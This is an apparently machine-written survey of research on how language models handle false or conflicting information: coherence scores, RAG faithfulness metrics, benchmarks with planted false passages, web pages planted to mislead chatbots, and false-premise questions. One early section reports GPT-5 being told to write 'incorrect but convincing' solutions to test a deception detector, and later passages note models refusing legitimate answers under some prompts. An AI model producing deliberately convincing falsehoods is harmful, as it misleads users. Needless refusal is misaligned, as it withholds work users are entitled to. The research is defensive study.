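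Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same answers to equivalent questions, such as a question and its paraphrase. They prove that changing a model as little as possible to make it coherent brings it closer to an ideal coherent model.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 to a question and 0.3 to its paraphrase. The smallest change that makes the two probabilities equal, measured by squared distance, sets both to 0.6. The squared distance to a model that is always right falls from 0.50 to 0.32. But the distance to a model that is always wrong also falls, from 0.90 to 0.72, because that model is coherent too. The proof shows improvement only if the ideal model is the right one.

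### A small model and GPT-5's deceptive answers

Qiu and colleagues also report experiments in which a 1B Llama model repeatedly resampled its answers to mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. So coherence can improve accuracy in mathematics, as majority-vote rewards did.

In another experiment, they did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers took on the style of the emotional ones. An answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers call this setup lightly cherry-picked, but it shows that answers can become more coherent by sharing a style.

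To test deception, the researchers had GPT-5 write solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics. For some groups, they told it to make the solutions "incorrect but convincing". They then scored the solutions with Qwen3-0.6B, a model too small to follow the mathematics.

One score, which they call LLM-as-a-judge, adds up the log-probabilities that the small model gives to each solution on its own. The other measures how much the solutions help the model predict one another:

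$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 P(a_1, \dots, a_n) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i).$$

If a second solution takes 100 bits to store on its own and 80 bits when the model is given the first, the pair has a PMI of 20 bits. The "judge" scored deceptive solutions higher than honest ones, but the deceptive solutions had lower PMI. Qiu and colleagues conclude that coherence can reveal deception in material that the model doesn't understand.

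The comparison is less impressive than its name suggests, because the researchers never asked the small model whether a solution was correct. The "judge" score measures only how predictable the text is, and fluent text can be predictable even when it is false. It is also hard to tell how well PMI would work as a detector, because the researchers plotted both scores against solution length but gave no AUROC or error rate.

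PMI may have worked because the deceptive solutions had little in common. Correct solutions to related problems tend to use the same methods and formulas, which makes them easier to predict from one another. GPT-5 was instructed to be wrong, but nothing pushed it to make the same mistake each time. Similarly, agreement among Lewis's witnesses is good evidence when false reports would probably differ.

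Qiu and colleagues argue that making answers plausible together across many related contexts "is equivalent to actually being truthful". This experiment can't support that claim, and they acknowledge that the signal might not detect deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training. A better test would have GPT-5 use the same false formula in all five solutions. If these solutions had as high a PMI as the honest ones, the score would be detecting inconsistent errors, so it would miss a consistent lie.

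## Scoring an answer by its support in a source

A consistent lie can pass any check that compares a model's answers only with one another. Comparing the answers with a document the model didn't write can expose the lie, if the document is correct. Systems that use retrieval-augmented generation already fetch such documents, and developers often grade the answers by a faithfulness score, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

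### Counting supported claims

*Ragas* (2023) describes a method that needs no reference answer. A language model splits the answer into short statements. It then reads them alongside the context and decides whether each one is "supported by the information present in the context". If $V$ is the set of supported statements and $S$ is the set of all statements, the score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

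*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the same formula and illustrates it with a question about the side effects of aspirin. The retrieved text lists stomach irritation and bleeding, kidney problems at high doses and, rarely, allergic reactions. Suppose a model answers that aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, allergic reactions and, at high doses, ringing in the ears. All three claims are true, but the text doesn't mention ringing in the ears, so the answer scores 2/3.

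The score also depends on how finely the program splits the answer. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025), a model splits one sentence about photosynthesis into four claims, three about what plants convert into glucose and one about oxygen. If the source supports all but the oxygen claim, the four claims score 3/4 and the unsplit sentence scores 0. People also don't always agree about support. Two annotators who labelled the same 100 claims for that study agreed on 78% of them.

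The Google benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues is stricter, because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims and the source supports each claim independently with probability 0.98. The average $F$ is 0.98, but only 67% of the answers pass the stricter rule. The benchmark's judges also disqualify any answer that doesn't do what the user asked, because otherwise a model could get full marks by copying one sentence from the document. Cheng and colleagues describe the second version, which uses the same prompts and newer judge models.

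DeepEval, another evaluation tool, checks only for claims that contradict the context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a model scored higher with no documents (0.978) than with retrieved documents (0.893 to 0.902), because without documents there was nothing to contradict.

The paper calls the first figure an artifact and advises developers to also check whether answers are relevant to the question. It treats the narrow range of the other scores as a good result, since the model kept to its passages whichever retrieval method supplied them. For the same reason, the score couldn't show which method found better passages.

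### How graders treat a supported falsehood

The *Ragas* prompt tests only whether the context supports a statement, so a false statement gets full credit if the context contains it. Jacovi and colleagues describe their aim as text that is "factually accurate with respect to given context". They told two of their three judges to set world knowledge aside, but still call the result a factuality score.

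Vectara, a company that makes software for retrieval-augmented generation, publishes a model that scores how well a premise supports a statement. The model's documentation gives an example in which the premise is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the statement is "The capital of France is Paris", and describes it as "factual but hallucinated". Here "factual" means true. But Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source a Deep Dive* defines a response as "factual" if its support score is above 0.5. By that definition, the factual answer given this premise would be Berlin, and Paris would be a hallucination.

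Fadeeva and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking their grader to label each claim twice, once for support and once for "the truth of the claim independently of the context". A claim can therefore be labeled both "faithful" and "False", a combination that a support score doesn't record.

### From support to accuracy

Let $f$ be the share of claims that the source supports, $p$ the accuracy of those claims and $u$ the accuracy of the rest. The accuracy of all the claims together is

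$$A = fp + (1-f)u.$$

Suppose a system has a faithfulness score of 0.95, and 80% of its supported claims and 50% of its unsupported claims are accurate. Its overall accuracy is then $A = 0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.785$. More than a fifth of its claims are false, and most of those come from the source. Removing every unsupported claim would raise accuracy only to 0.80.

If $p$ and $u$ stay fixed, raising $f$ improves accuracy only when $p$ is greater than $u$. With $p = 0.60$ and $u = 0.90$, raising $f$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60. In an answer with 100 claims, a developer could make this change by deleting the 50 unsupported ones. The answer would then be perfectly faithful, but the number of true claims would fall from 75 to 30.

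In practice $p$ and $u$ may change too. A model under pressure to cite its sources might first drop the unsupported claims with the lowest confidence, which would raise $u$. The faithfulness score gives only $f$, so a developer has to measure $p$ and $u$ separately.

Fadeeva and colleagues measured both support and truth for long answers to 76 questions, written by four small models with passages from Wikipedia. For Llama 3B, 91.0% of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 37.3%. Even if every supported claim was true, 53.7% of all claims were true but unsupported, so $u$ is at least 0.86.

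The low support was deliberate, because the prompt asked for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the model's own knowledge. The estimate of $u$ is also rough. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims first. Only about 40% of its "False" and "Unverifiable" labels were right, so student volunteers rechecked all of them, including those on 359 claims from Llama 3B. About 90% of the "True" labels were right, and the volunteers did not recheck all of them.

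### FaithEval

In the counterfactual part of FaithEval, Ming and colleagues in effect set $p$ to zero, because the answer that the passage supports is always false. They started from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. For each question they picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of evidence for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats, the passage says that wood floats because it is magnetic, and cites as evidence centuries of observations and the practices of early Scandinavian shipbuilders.

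A second model checked that each passage supported the chosen option and no other. This part contains about 1,000 of the benchmark's 4,900 questions. A simple text search found the planted answer in 68.9% of the passages, and results on those questions followed the same pattern as the rest.

Ming and colleagues gave 18 models passages with a false answer planted in them, told the models to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and gave credit for the planted answer. GPT-4o had answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. With the false passage, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time. People who read a sample of the passages found the planted answer 95% of the time, so the passages weren't hard to follow. Ming and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-4o's other answers were true.

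Some models' ranks changed a great deal between the two tests:

| Model | Rank for true answers, no passage | Rank for planted answers, false passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 3 |

The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.44 across all 18 models. Models with more scientific knowledge tended to follow false passages less often, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still follow a false passage when instructed to.

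Another part of FaithEval combines two versions of a passage, each supporting a different answer. For a question about the tiger's name in the novel *Life of Pi*, both the real name and an invented one would pass a support check, since a passage supports each. Ming and colleagues instead told models to reply "conflict", which GPT-4o did in 93% of cases and Phi-3-medium in 4%. But on ordinary passages with no conflict, the instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

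A high score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions means that a model followed the passage, but researchers sometimes report it as a measure of truth. *TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang) describes accuracy on its four datasets, which include FaithEval, as a "direct assessment of the factual correctness" of the answers. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scores 4.6% with no documents, 61.3% with documents and 69.5% with the paper's method. The paper appears to use the counterfactual questions, because its no-document scores for two other models match those in *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which used them.

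GPT-4o-mini picks the planted falsehood on 4.6% of the school science questions when it isn't shown the passage and on 69.5% when it is. The increase is in false answers, and the 4.6% is not the model's accuracy. When Ming and colleagues counted true answers, it ranked seventh of the 18 models.

### When following the source is the goal

Telling a model to use only the supplied text is often sensible. A model normally hasn't been trained on a hospital's notes on a patient or a firm's contracts, so anything it adds about them from stored knowledge is close to a guess. The same goes for events after its training. In these cases $p$ is usually much greater than $u$, and more support means more accuracy.

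A good source can help a model even on questions of general knowledge. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini unaltered passages for two sets of questions, its accuracy rose from 45.6% to 89.9% on one set and from 68.7% to 97.9% on the other.

For some questions, the text settles what is true. The tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker because that is his name in the novel. "The lease requires 30 days' notice" is true if the lease contains that term, even if a court would strike it out. A model can also make a true statement about a doubtful claim by attributing the claim to its source. "The passages give 1967 as the year of the first iPhone" is true if they do, even though the year is wrong.

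One prompting method presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's view. The question is then about the text, so the answer planted in the passage is the right one. Zhang and colleagues report that this method raised the scores of three small models on FaithEval's counterfactual questions by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

Users differ in what they want, and Wu and colleagues built their benchmark around three kinds of request. A context-exclusive request allows only the documents. A context-first request allows stored knowledge when the documents don't help, and a memory-first request allows the documents when the model is unsure. Applied to the iPhone question, and assuming that the model confidently remembers 2007, the correct answers would be:

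| Request | Passages give 2007 | Passages give 1967 | Passages are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | 2007 | 1967 | "I don't know" |
| Context-first | 2007 | 1967 | 2007 |
| Memory-first | 2007 | 2007 | 2007 |

Wu and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on three datasets. To pass a question, a model had to answer it correctly under all nine conditions, and none passed more than 50% of the questions. This standard is demanding, since a model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each condition would pass only 39% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B, however, sometimes scored close to zero.

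Restricting a model to its documents raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the documents disagreed with its stored knowledge, and lowered it by up to 17 points when they agreed. In samples of questions that models had answered correctly until the restriction applied, between 52% and 98% of the new errors, depending on the model and dataset, were replies of "I don't know", even though a passage contained the answer. A support check that looks only at claims does not penalize these replies, because they make no claims to check.

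### Making models keep to their documents

Developers can also enforce faithfulness to source documents while a model writes. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares the probabilities of possible next words with and without the documents, and favours words that the documents make more likely. A related method, COIECD, detects changes in entropy that suggest a knowledge conflict and adjusts the probabilities in response.

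Zhang and colleagues argue that such methods work by "forcibly suppressing the model's parametric knowledge". They tested the methods on MuSiQue and SQuAD, two sets of reading questions, using passages in which other researchers had replaced correct names with wrong ones. As in FaithEval, an answer counted as correct if it matched the altered passage.

They sorted the errors by comparing each answer with the one the model gave without a passage. Sometimes the model kept its own answer. At other times it changed its answer to something in the passage that was not the expected name. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates were:

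| Method | Dataset | Kept its own answer | Took the wrong item from the passage | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MuSiQue | 13.6% | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| COIECD | MuSiQue | 5.7% | 17.7% | 34.1% |
| FaithfulRAG | MuSiQue | 7.4% | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| None | SQuAD | 16.4% | 7.1% | 30.5% |
| COIECD | SQuAD | 7.2% | 20.2% | 35.0% |
| FaithfulRAG | SQuAD | 9.0% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

COIECD made the model give up more of its own answers. But the model then often picked the wrong answer from the passage, and total errors rose. Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that a model needs its knowledge of a subject to understand a text about it. The error counts fit that explanation but don't test it directly.

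Zhang and colleagues also looked at answers that matched either the original name, which was correct, or its replacement. With COIECD, the share of these answers that matched the original fell from 17.6% to 9.2% on MuSiQue and from 20.7% to 10.7% on SQuAD. The method roughly halved the share of correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues count this as an improvement in faithfulness.

The drop in correct answers was usually smaller when the passages were accurate. On unaltered passages, Llama-3.1-8B got 84.0% of MuSiQue questions and 95.2% of SQuAD questions right without any special method. With COIECD it got 83.3% and 95.1%, and with CAD 81.9% and 91.1%. KRE, which uses role-play prompts, did much worse, at 38.3% and 81.4%. On MuSiQue, this was because the model often refused to answer.

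FaithfulRAG, the researchers' method, has the model write down what it knows about the question and then finds the parts of the passage closest to those facts. The model drafts an answer from these parts and uses the whole passage if they are not enough. On SQuAD, this reduced both kinds of error. On MuSiQue, the model kept its own answer less often but took the wrong item from the passage slightly more often. FaithfulRAG also lowered the share of original names, to 11.8% on MuSiQue and 13.5% on SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues say that the method preserves high-quality stored knowledge and rejects inconsistent contexts, but the tests on altered passages can't show that because the answer key counts the wrong name as correct.

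### Estimating support and truth separately

Fadeeva and colleagues set out to find false claims, whether or not the source supports them. Their method, FRANQ, applies the accuracy formula to one claim $c$ at a time:

$$P(c\text{ true}) = P(c\text{ supported})\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{supported}) + P(c\text{ unsupported})\,P(c\text{ true}\mid\text{unsupported}).$$

A classifier called AlignScore estimates the probability that the passages support a claim. In long answers, the program estimates the truth of a supported claim from the probability the model gives to the claim's wording when it has the passages. For an unsupported claim, it recalculates that probability without the passages. It then uses a few hundred labelled claims to convert these numbers into realistic probabilities of truth, separately for supported and unsupported claims.

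One claim in their data is that the best time to harvest chestnuts is during a ripening window of 10 to 30 days. The passage mentions the window but doesn't call it the best time, and AlignScore gives the claim 0.61. If a supported claim has an estimated 0.9 probability of being true and an unsupported one has 0.7, the estimate for this claim is $0.61 \times 0.9 + 0.39 \times 0.7 = 0.82$. A strict support check might reject the claim.

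AlignScore is good at the job it was trained for. On long answers from Llama 3B, it had an AUROC of 0.856 for support. But support was a poor guide to truth in the same model's short answers, as these AUROCs for detecting false answers show:

| Questions | AlignScore | Semantic entropy | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.748 |
| PopQA | 0.566 | 0.776 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.631 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
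| SimpleQA | 0.645 | 0.863 | 0.877 |

FRANQ was much better than AlignScore, but only slightly better than semantic entropy on three of the four datasets and slightly worse on the other. Most of its advantage over AlignScore therefore seems to come from measuring the model's uncertainty rather than from treating supported and unsupported claims differently. For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy on supported claims and a similar measure of disagreement among samples on unsupported ones, so it may miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Long answers were harder, and FRANQ's AUROC for truth on them was only 0.64.

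The researchers also had GPT-4o insert plausible errors, such as wrong dates and places, into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how well each method picked out answers to reject, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. AlignScore scored −0.03, semantic entropy 0.45 and FRANQ 0.48. In this test, the best estimate of whether a supported claim was true changed from semantic entropy to the probability the model gave the answer without the passages. A developer would know to make this change only if they already suspected the source.

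## What false documents do to answers and confidence

To measure the harm a false document can do, researchers first ask a model questions with no document and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then ask those questions again, each with a document that supports a false answer. If the model now gets a question wrong, the document is the likely cause. The true answer still counts as correct, unlike in FaithEval's counterfactual test.

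### Measuring the change

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, defines three measures. Let $W$ be the questions that a model answers correctly alone, and $E_c$ the ones among them that it gets wrong after reading the documents $c$. The override rate is

$$\frac{|E_c|}{|W|}.$$

Confidence inflation is how much higher the average confidence of the model's wrong answers is when it reads false documents than when it reads correct ones. Yigit-Sert rated confidence by hand, giving 0 to a hedged answer, 1 to a neutral one and 2 to an assertive one. The third measure is accuracy on all the questions, including those the model couldn't answer alone, plotted against the share of false documents.

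The override rate counts every correct answer that a model stops giving, so a model that replies "I don't know" scores badly even if it never repeats a falsehood. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) count only how often a model gives the planted false answer, which they call false-answer adoption.

### Plausible errors and unsure models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, took 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each source document by different amounts. A drug dose could range from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value. The name Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

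When GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and its own 33% of the time. Claude Opus did better, giving the document's answer 31% of the time and its own 59% of the time. When only the document was right, both models gave the document's answer 90% of the time.

Models followed mild alterations more often than extreme ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the original document gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It still answered 20 mg when the dose in the document was altered to 300 mg, but answered 45 mg when the dose was altered to 45 mg.

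Models also followed the document more often when they were less sure of their own answer. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Confidence is therefore weak protection, because even at the 4.5-point rate, a model that was certain of its answer would follow the document only 45 points less often than one with no confidence.

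### Mixing true and false passages

Yigit-Sert took 100 questions from TruthfulQA and gave two models three passages for each. GPT-4o had answered 74 of the questions correctly alone and Llama-3.1-8B had answered 49. The override rates were:

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| 2 correct, 1 false | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| 1 correct, 2 false | 0.459 | 0.583 |
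| 3 false | 0.568 | 0.563 |

GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers (38%) when all three passages were correct and 42 (57%) when all three were false. The 57% override rate means little without the 38% baseline, because the falsehoods account for a net loss of only 14 answers. When one of the three passages was correct, that extra loss fell to 6.

The first row shows surprisingly many errors. A program picked the "correct" passages from Wikipedia, and Yigit-Sert suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. The confidence ratings support this explanation. With three false passages, confidence inflation was about 1.6 for both models. Ratings can't exceed 2, so wrong answers must have averaged at most 0.4 with correct passages and at least 1.6 with false ones. Most of the errors in the first row were probably hedged answers that didn't state the fact, while most in the last row were plain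 assertions. In one example, a model said that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, then changed its answer to 97 billion after reading the false passages.

### Context compliance

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use "context compliance" to mean that retrieved text controls a model's answer even though the text conflicts with the model's own knowledge. In their harshest test, they took 500 TruthfulQA questions and supplied the most common misconception about each as the only document. With a standard retrieval prompt, accuracy was 15.0%. They didn't ask the same questions without a document, so the test can't show how much the misconceptions lowered accuracy.

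They also made a clean and an altered version of the documents for 2,250 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84.9% right with clean documents, 63.0% with altered ones and 44.7% with none. The altered documents still helped because many had one statement changed and kept enough evidence to work out the answer. Three Claude models scored between 76% and 79% with altered documents. Gemini had written the alterations, though, so they may have been less convincing to models from another developer.

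### Newer models and silent agreement

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (November 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers generated false documents for 86 questions in psychology, economics and health. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time.

In multiple-choice tests, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, but they usually rejected FaithEval's passages. Tests with claims as odd as wood being magnetic therefore probably underestimate how often these models accept a plausible falsehood.

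Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. With Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning but not in the explanation to the user.

Luo and colleagues then put the documents into realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. Models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. The models supplied the plausibility ratings, so a falsehood rated plausible might still be obvious to an expert.

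### Why confidence doesn't fall

A misleading document can make a model give wrong answers consistently, rather than alternate between right and wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a version of the passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead. With the misleading passage, the share of right answers was close to zero on many questions.

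The researchers then picked out questions that a model had mostly answered correctly alone and mostly got wrong after reading the misleading passage. They measured uncertainty from the $K$ highest raw scores, $a_1$ to $a_K$, that the model gives to possible next tokens:

$$\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

High scores mean low uncertainty. All three models stayed confident, although a model that detected the conflict should have become more uncertain. Uncertainty even fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. This measurement covers only the tokens in each answer that the model was most certain about, so it may have been less certain about the rest.

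Resampling doesn't help either. Suppose a model without a document gives the right answer in 12 of 15 samples and a different wrong answer in each of the other three. Its semantic entropy is 0.72. If it then reads a false page and gives the page's answer all 15 times, the entropy falls to 0. A detector that flags high entropy would rate the false answer as more reliable than the true one.

All 15 samples agree because they are based on the same page, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct. To expose the error, a developer has to remove the page or replace it with one from another source.

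### Pages planted on the web

In May 2024, Google's search engine showed users advice to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke on a forum and a satirical article. Such pages can end up in an AI system's answers even if their writers didn't have AI in mind, but some people have written them to test AI systems.

Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an article on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked, according to Germain's account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

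A researcher made up a skin condition called bixonimania to test AI, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the answers went to users who had asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the condition. A chatbot can pick up a false page through search or training, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

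A planted page can easily mislead a model about an invented contest or disease because no true account competes with it, either on the web or in the model's stored knowledge. Lai and Huang tested how much that knowledge matters, using 3,629 questions about news events and passages that each supported a true answer, a false answer or neither. In their basic prompt, they warned models that the passage might be incorrect and told them to give the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 still adopted the false answer on 43% of questions about events from before its training cutoff and on 92% of questions about later events. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 34% and 81%. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, though a second model agreed with 92% of its verdicts in a sample.

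### What a defence costs when the document is right

Any defence that makes a model trust documents less will also make it reject some that are right. Pham and Tran give a right answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is right, a method that handles conflicts by a fixed rule has an expected score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right documents and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. The score is a straight line in $\pi$, so a rule that is best when most documents are right may do badly when most are wrong.

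One study tested thirteen methods on questions whose supporting facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and multiplied the scores by 100. With a Qwen model, methods that relied on the documents scored 64 to 72 when the documents were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's own knowledge, scored 40 with right documents and −8 with wrong ones. A method that relied on the documents and scored 70 and −60 in those two cases would beat Astute RAG overall only if more than 63% of the documents were right.

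The same arithmetic gives a break-even share of false documents for other defences. Above that share, a defence prevents more errors than it causes, if both kinds of error count equally.

| Defence | Model | Benefit with false documents | Cost with right documents | Break-even share of false documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the answers with and without the document by their probability | GPT-4o | 19.7 points | 6.4 points | 25% |
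| Add four more documents | GPT-4o | 19.9 points | 3.5 points | 15% |
| Add four more documents | Claude Opus | 5.0 points | 12.3 points | 71% |
| Compare the model's answer with the document step by step | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 points | 17.7 points | 54% |
| Warn that the document may mislead | o4-mini | 7.1 points | 2.5 points | 26% |

The benefits and losses come from different tests, so the break-even shares are only roughly comparable. In the first three rows, which use ClashEval, the share is of conflicts in which either the model or the document was right. Wu and colleagues report that the method in the first row raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But 89% of ClashEval's records have an altered document, by Pham and Tran's count. The same method could lower accuracy in a library where nearly all the documents are right.

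**Comparing sources.** The extra documents in the second and third rows were the ones most similar to the question. They helped GPT-4o return to its own correct answer, but Claude Opus gained almost no correct answers from them and more often gave an answer from neither the original document nor its own memory. Extra web pages also add little if they were copied from one another.

The answer-first method in the fourth row comes from Chen and colleagues. The model states the document's answer and its own, finds the statement on which they conflict, and judges whether that statement contradicts established facts. Accuracy on altered documents rose from 63.0% to 78.1%, but accuracy on clean ones fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. Oddly, the model did better with altered documents than with clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that lenient scoring may have given credit for some hedged answers, which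 would make the true benefit smaller.

To resist a false passage, a model also needs a correct answer of its own. Lai and Huang told o4-mini to answer from its own knowledge first and to keep that answer if the passage disagreed. On 902 questions about recent events, it still adopted the passage's false answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% under the basic prompt.

Lai and Huang also tested a prompt that told models to verify the passage before answering from it. All five models tested on older events then adopted the false answer more often, by 6 to 53 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it refused to answer. On 186 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered correctly with either passage, with this prompt it repeated the false passage and refused to answer from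 the true one.

The prompt asked whether the passage contained enough evidence and was "internally consistent and relevant". These are tests of coherence, and a well-written false passage passes them. The prompt also told the model to base its answer on the passage, which seems to have caused most of the rise in adoption. On recent events, o4-mini's adoption rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3% when the prompt told it to prioritize the passage and included no check, and to 95.6% when the prompt included the check.

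The warning in the last row of the table, which told models that the passage might be misleading and that their own knowledge took priority, did better. On older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to the verification prompt, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point in every model. That change was small partly because the models already knew many of the answers. On recent events, the warning lowered o4-mini's accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points, and the model still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

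### Knowing which side to believe

Disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show which of them is wrong. AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding, favours the document more strongly the more the document changes the model's predictions. When Pham and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong documents, the average strength of this preference was about the same for questions the model could answer alone (0.375) as for those it couldn't (0.367). In 267 cases where the model knew the answer and the document was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary prompt. When the documents were right, however, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method.

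In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect statements that conflict with a model's stored knowledge, then trained the model to pay more attention to those statements. On one set of altered passages, Llama-3.1-8B then gave the altered answer 91.7% of the time, up from 49.0%. Like FaithfulRAG's developers, they count this as greater faithfulness, but a model trained this way would also repeat claims from a planted web page more often.

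To choose between a document and the model, a system needs separate evidence about both. Where the document comes from can supply some of it. In Pham and Tran's method, the user states how often documents of this kind are right, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer taken from them. They trained it on data where 25% of the documents were right, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose it gives a document's answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If the user says the source is right half the time, the odds triple and the probability rises to 0.82. If the user says it is right only 10% of the time, the odds fall to a third and the probability drops to 0.33. The system gives an answer only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so it would reject this one even if it were correct.

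When given the true share of correct documents, this method beat the best fixed rule by 21 to 26 points in the Qwen tests where half or fewer of the documents were right. The advantage disappeared as the share approached 100%. The method also relies on the model knowing the subject. On a set of housing law questions, the model alone was wrong 60% of the time, and the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt that let the model read the document.

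## Questions that assume something false

The question itself can also contain a falsehood. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) gives an example from Syn-QA², a benchmark whose developers swapped names in database entries: "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

A presupposition is a premise that a question takes for granted. Asking what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe presupposes that she was his mother. Any answer that names a year implies that this is true, so only a reply that rejects the premise can be right. The year Goethe was born, 1749, fits the question best, but it is no truer an answer than 1950.

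CREPE, a benchmark of real questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, includes one about how physicists "catch" subatomic particles for a particle accelerator. Accelerators usually get their protons by stripping the electrons from hydrogen gas, so physicists don't have to catch them. A model could answer with five paragraphs about particle traps, all consistent with the question and one another but almost entirely false.

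### Wrong answers and unsound questions

If someone asks for the year of Goethe's birth and a model replies 1750, a better model could give a better answer. If someone asks when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe, no direct answer is better than another. Let $q$ be the presupposition and $a$ a direct answer. Since $a$ can be true only if $q$ is true,

$$P(a) = P(q)\,P(a \mid q).$$

Suppose a question's premise has a 0.1 probability of being true, and an answer has a 0.95 probability of being right if the premise is true. The answer is then right with probability 0.095, but a confidence score that reflects only the second probability would be 0.95. Repeated sampling has the same weakness, because a model that accepts the premise every time may also give the same answer every time.

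Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one score can catch both kinds of error. The test used five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, and also trained a probe on the models' activations to recognise unanswerable questions. For Gemma 2 2B, the average scores, in standardised units, were:

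| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
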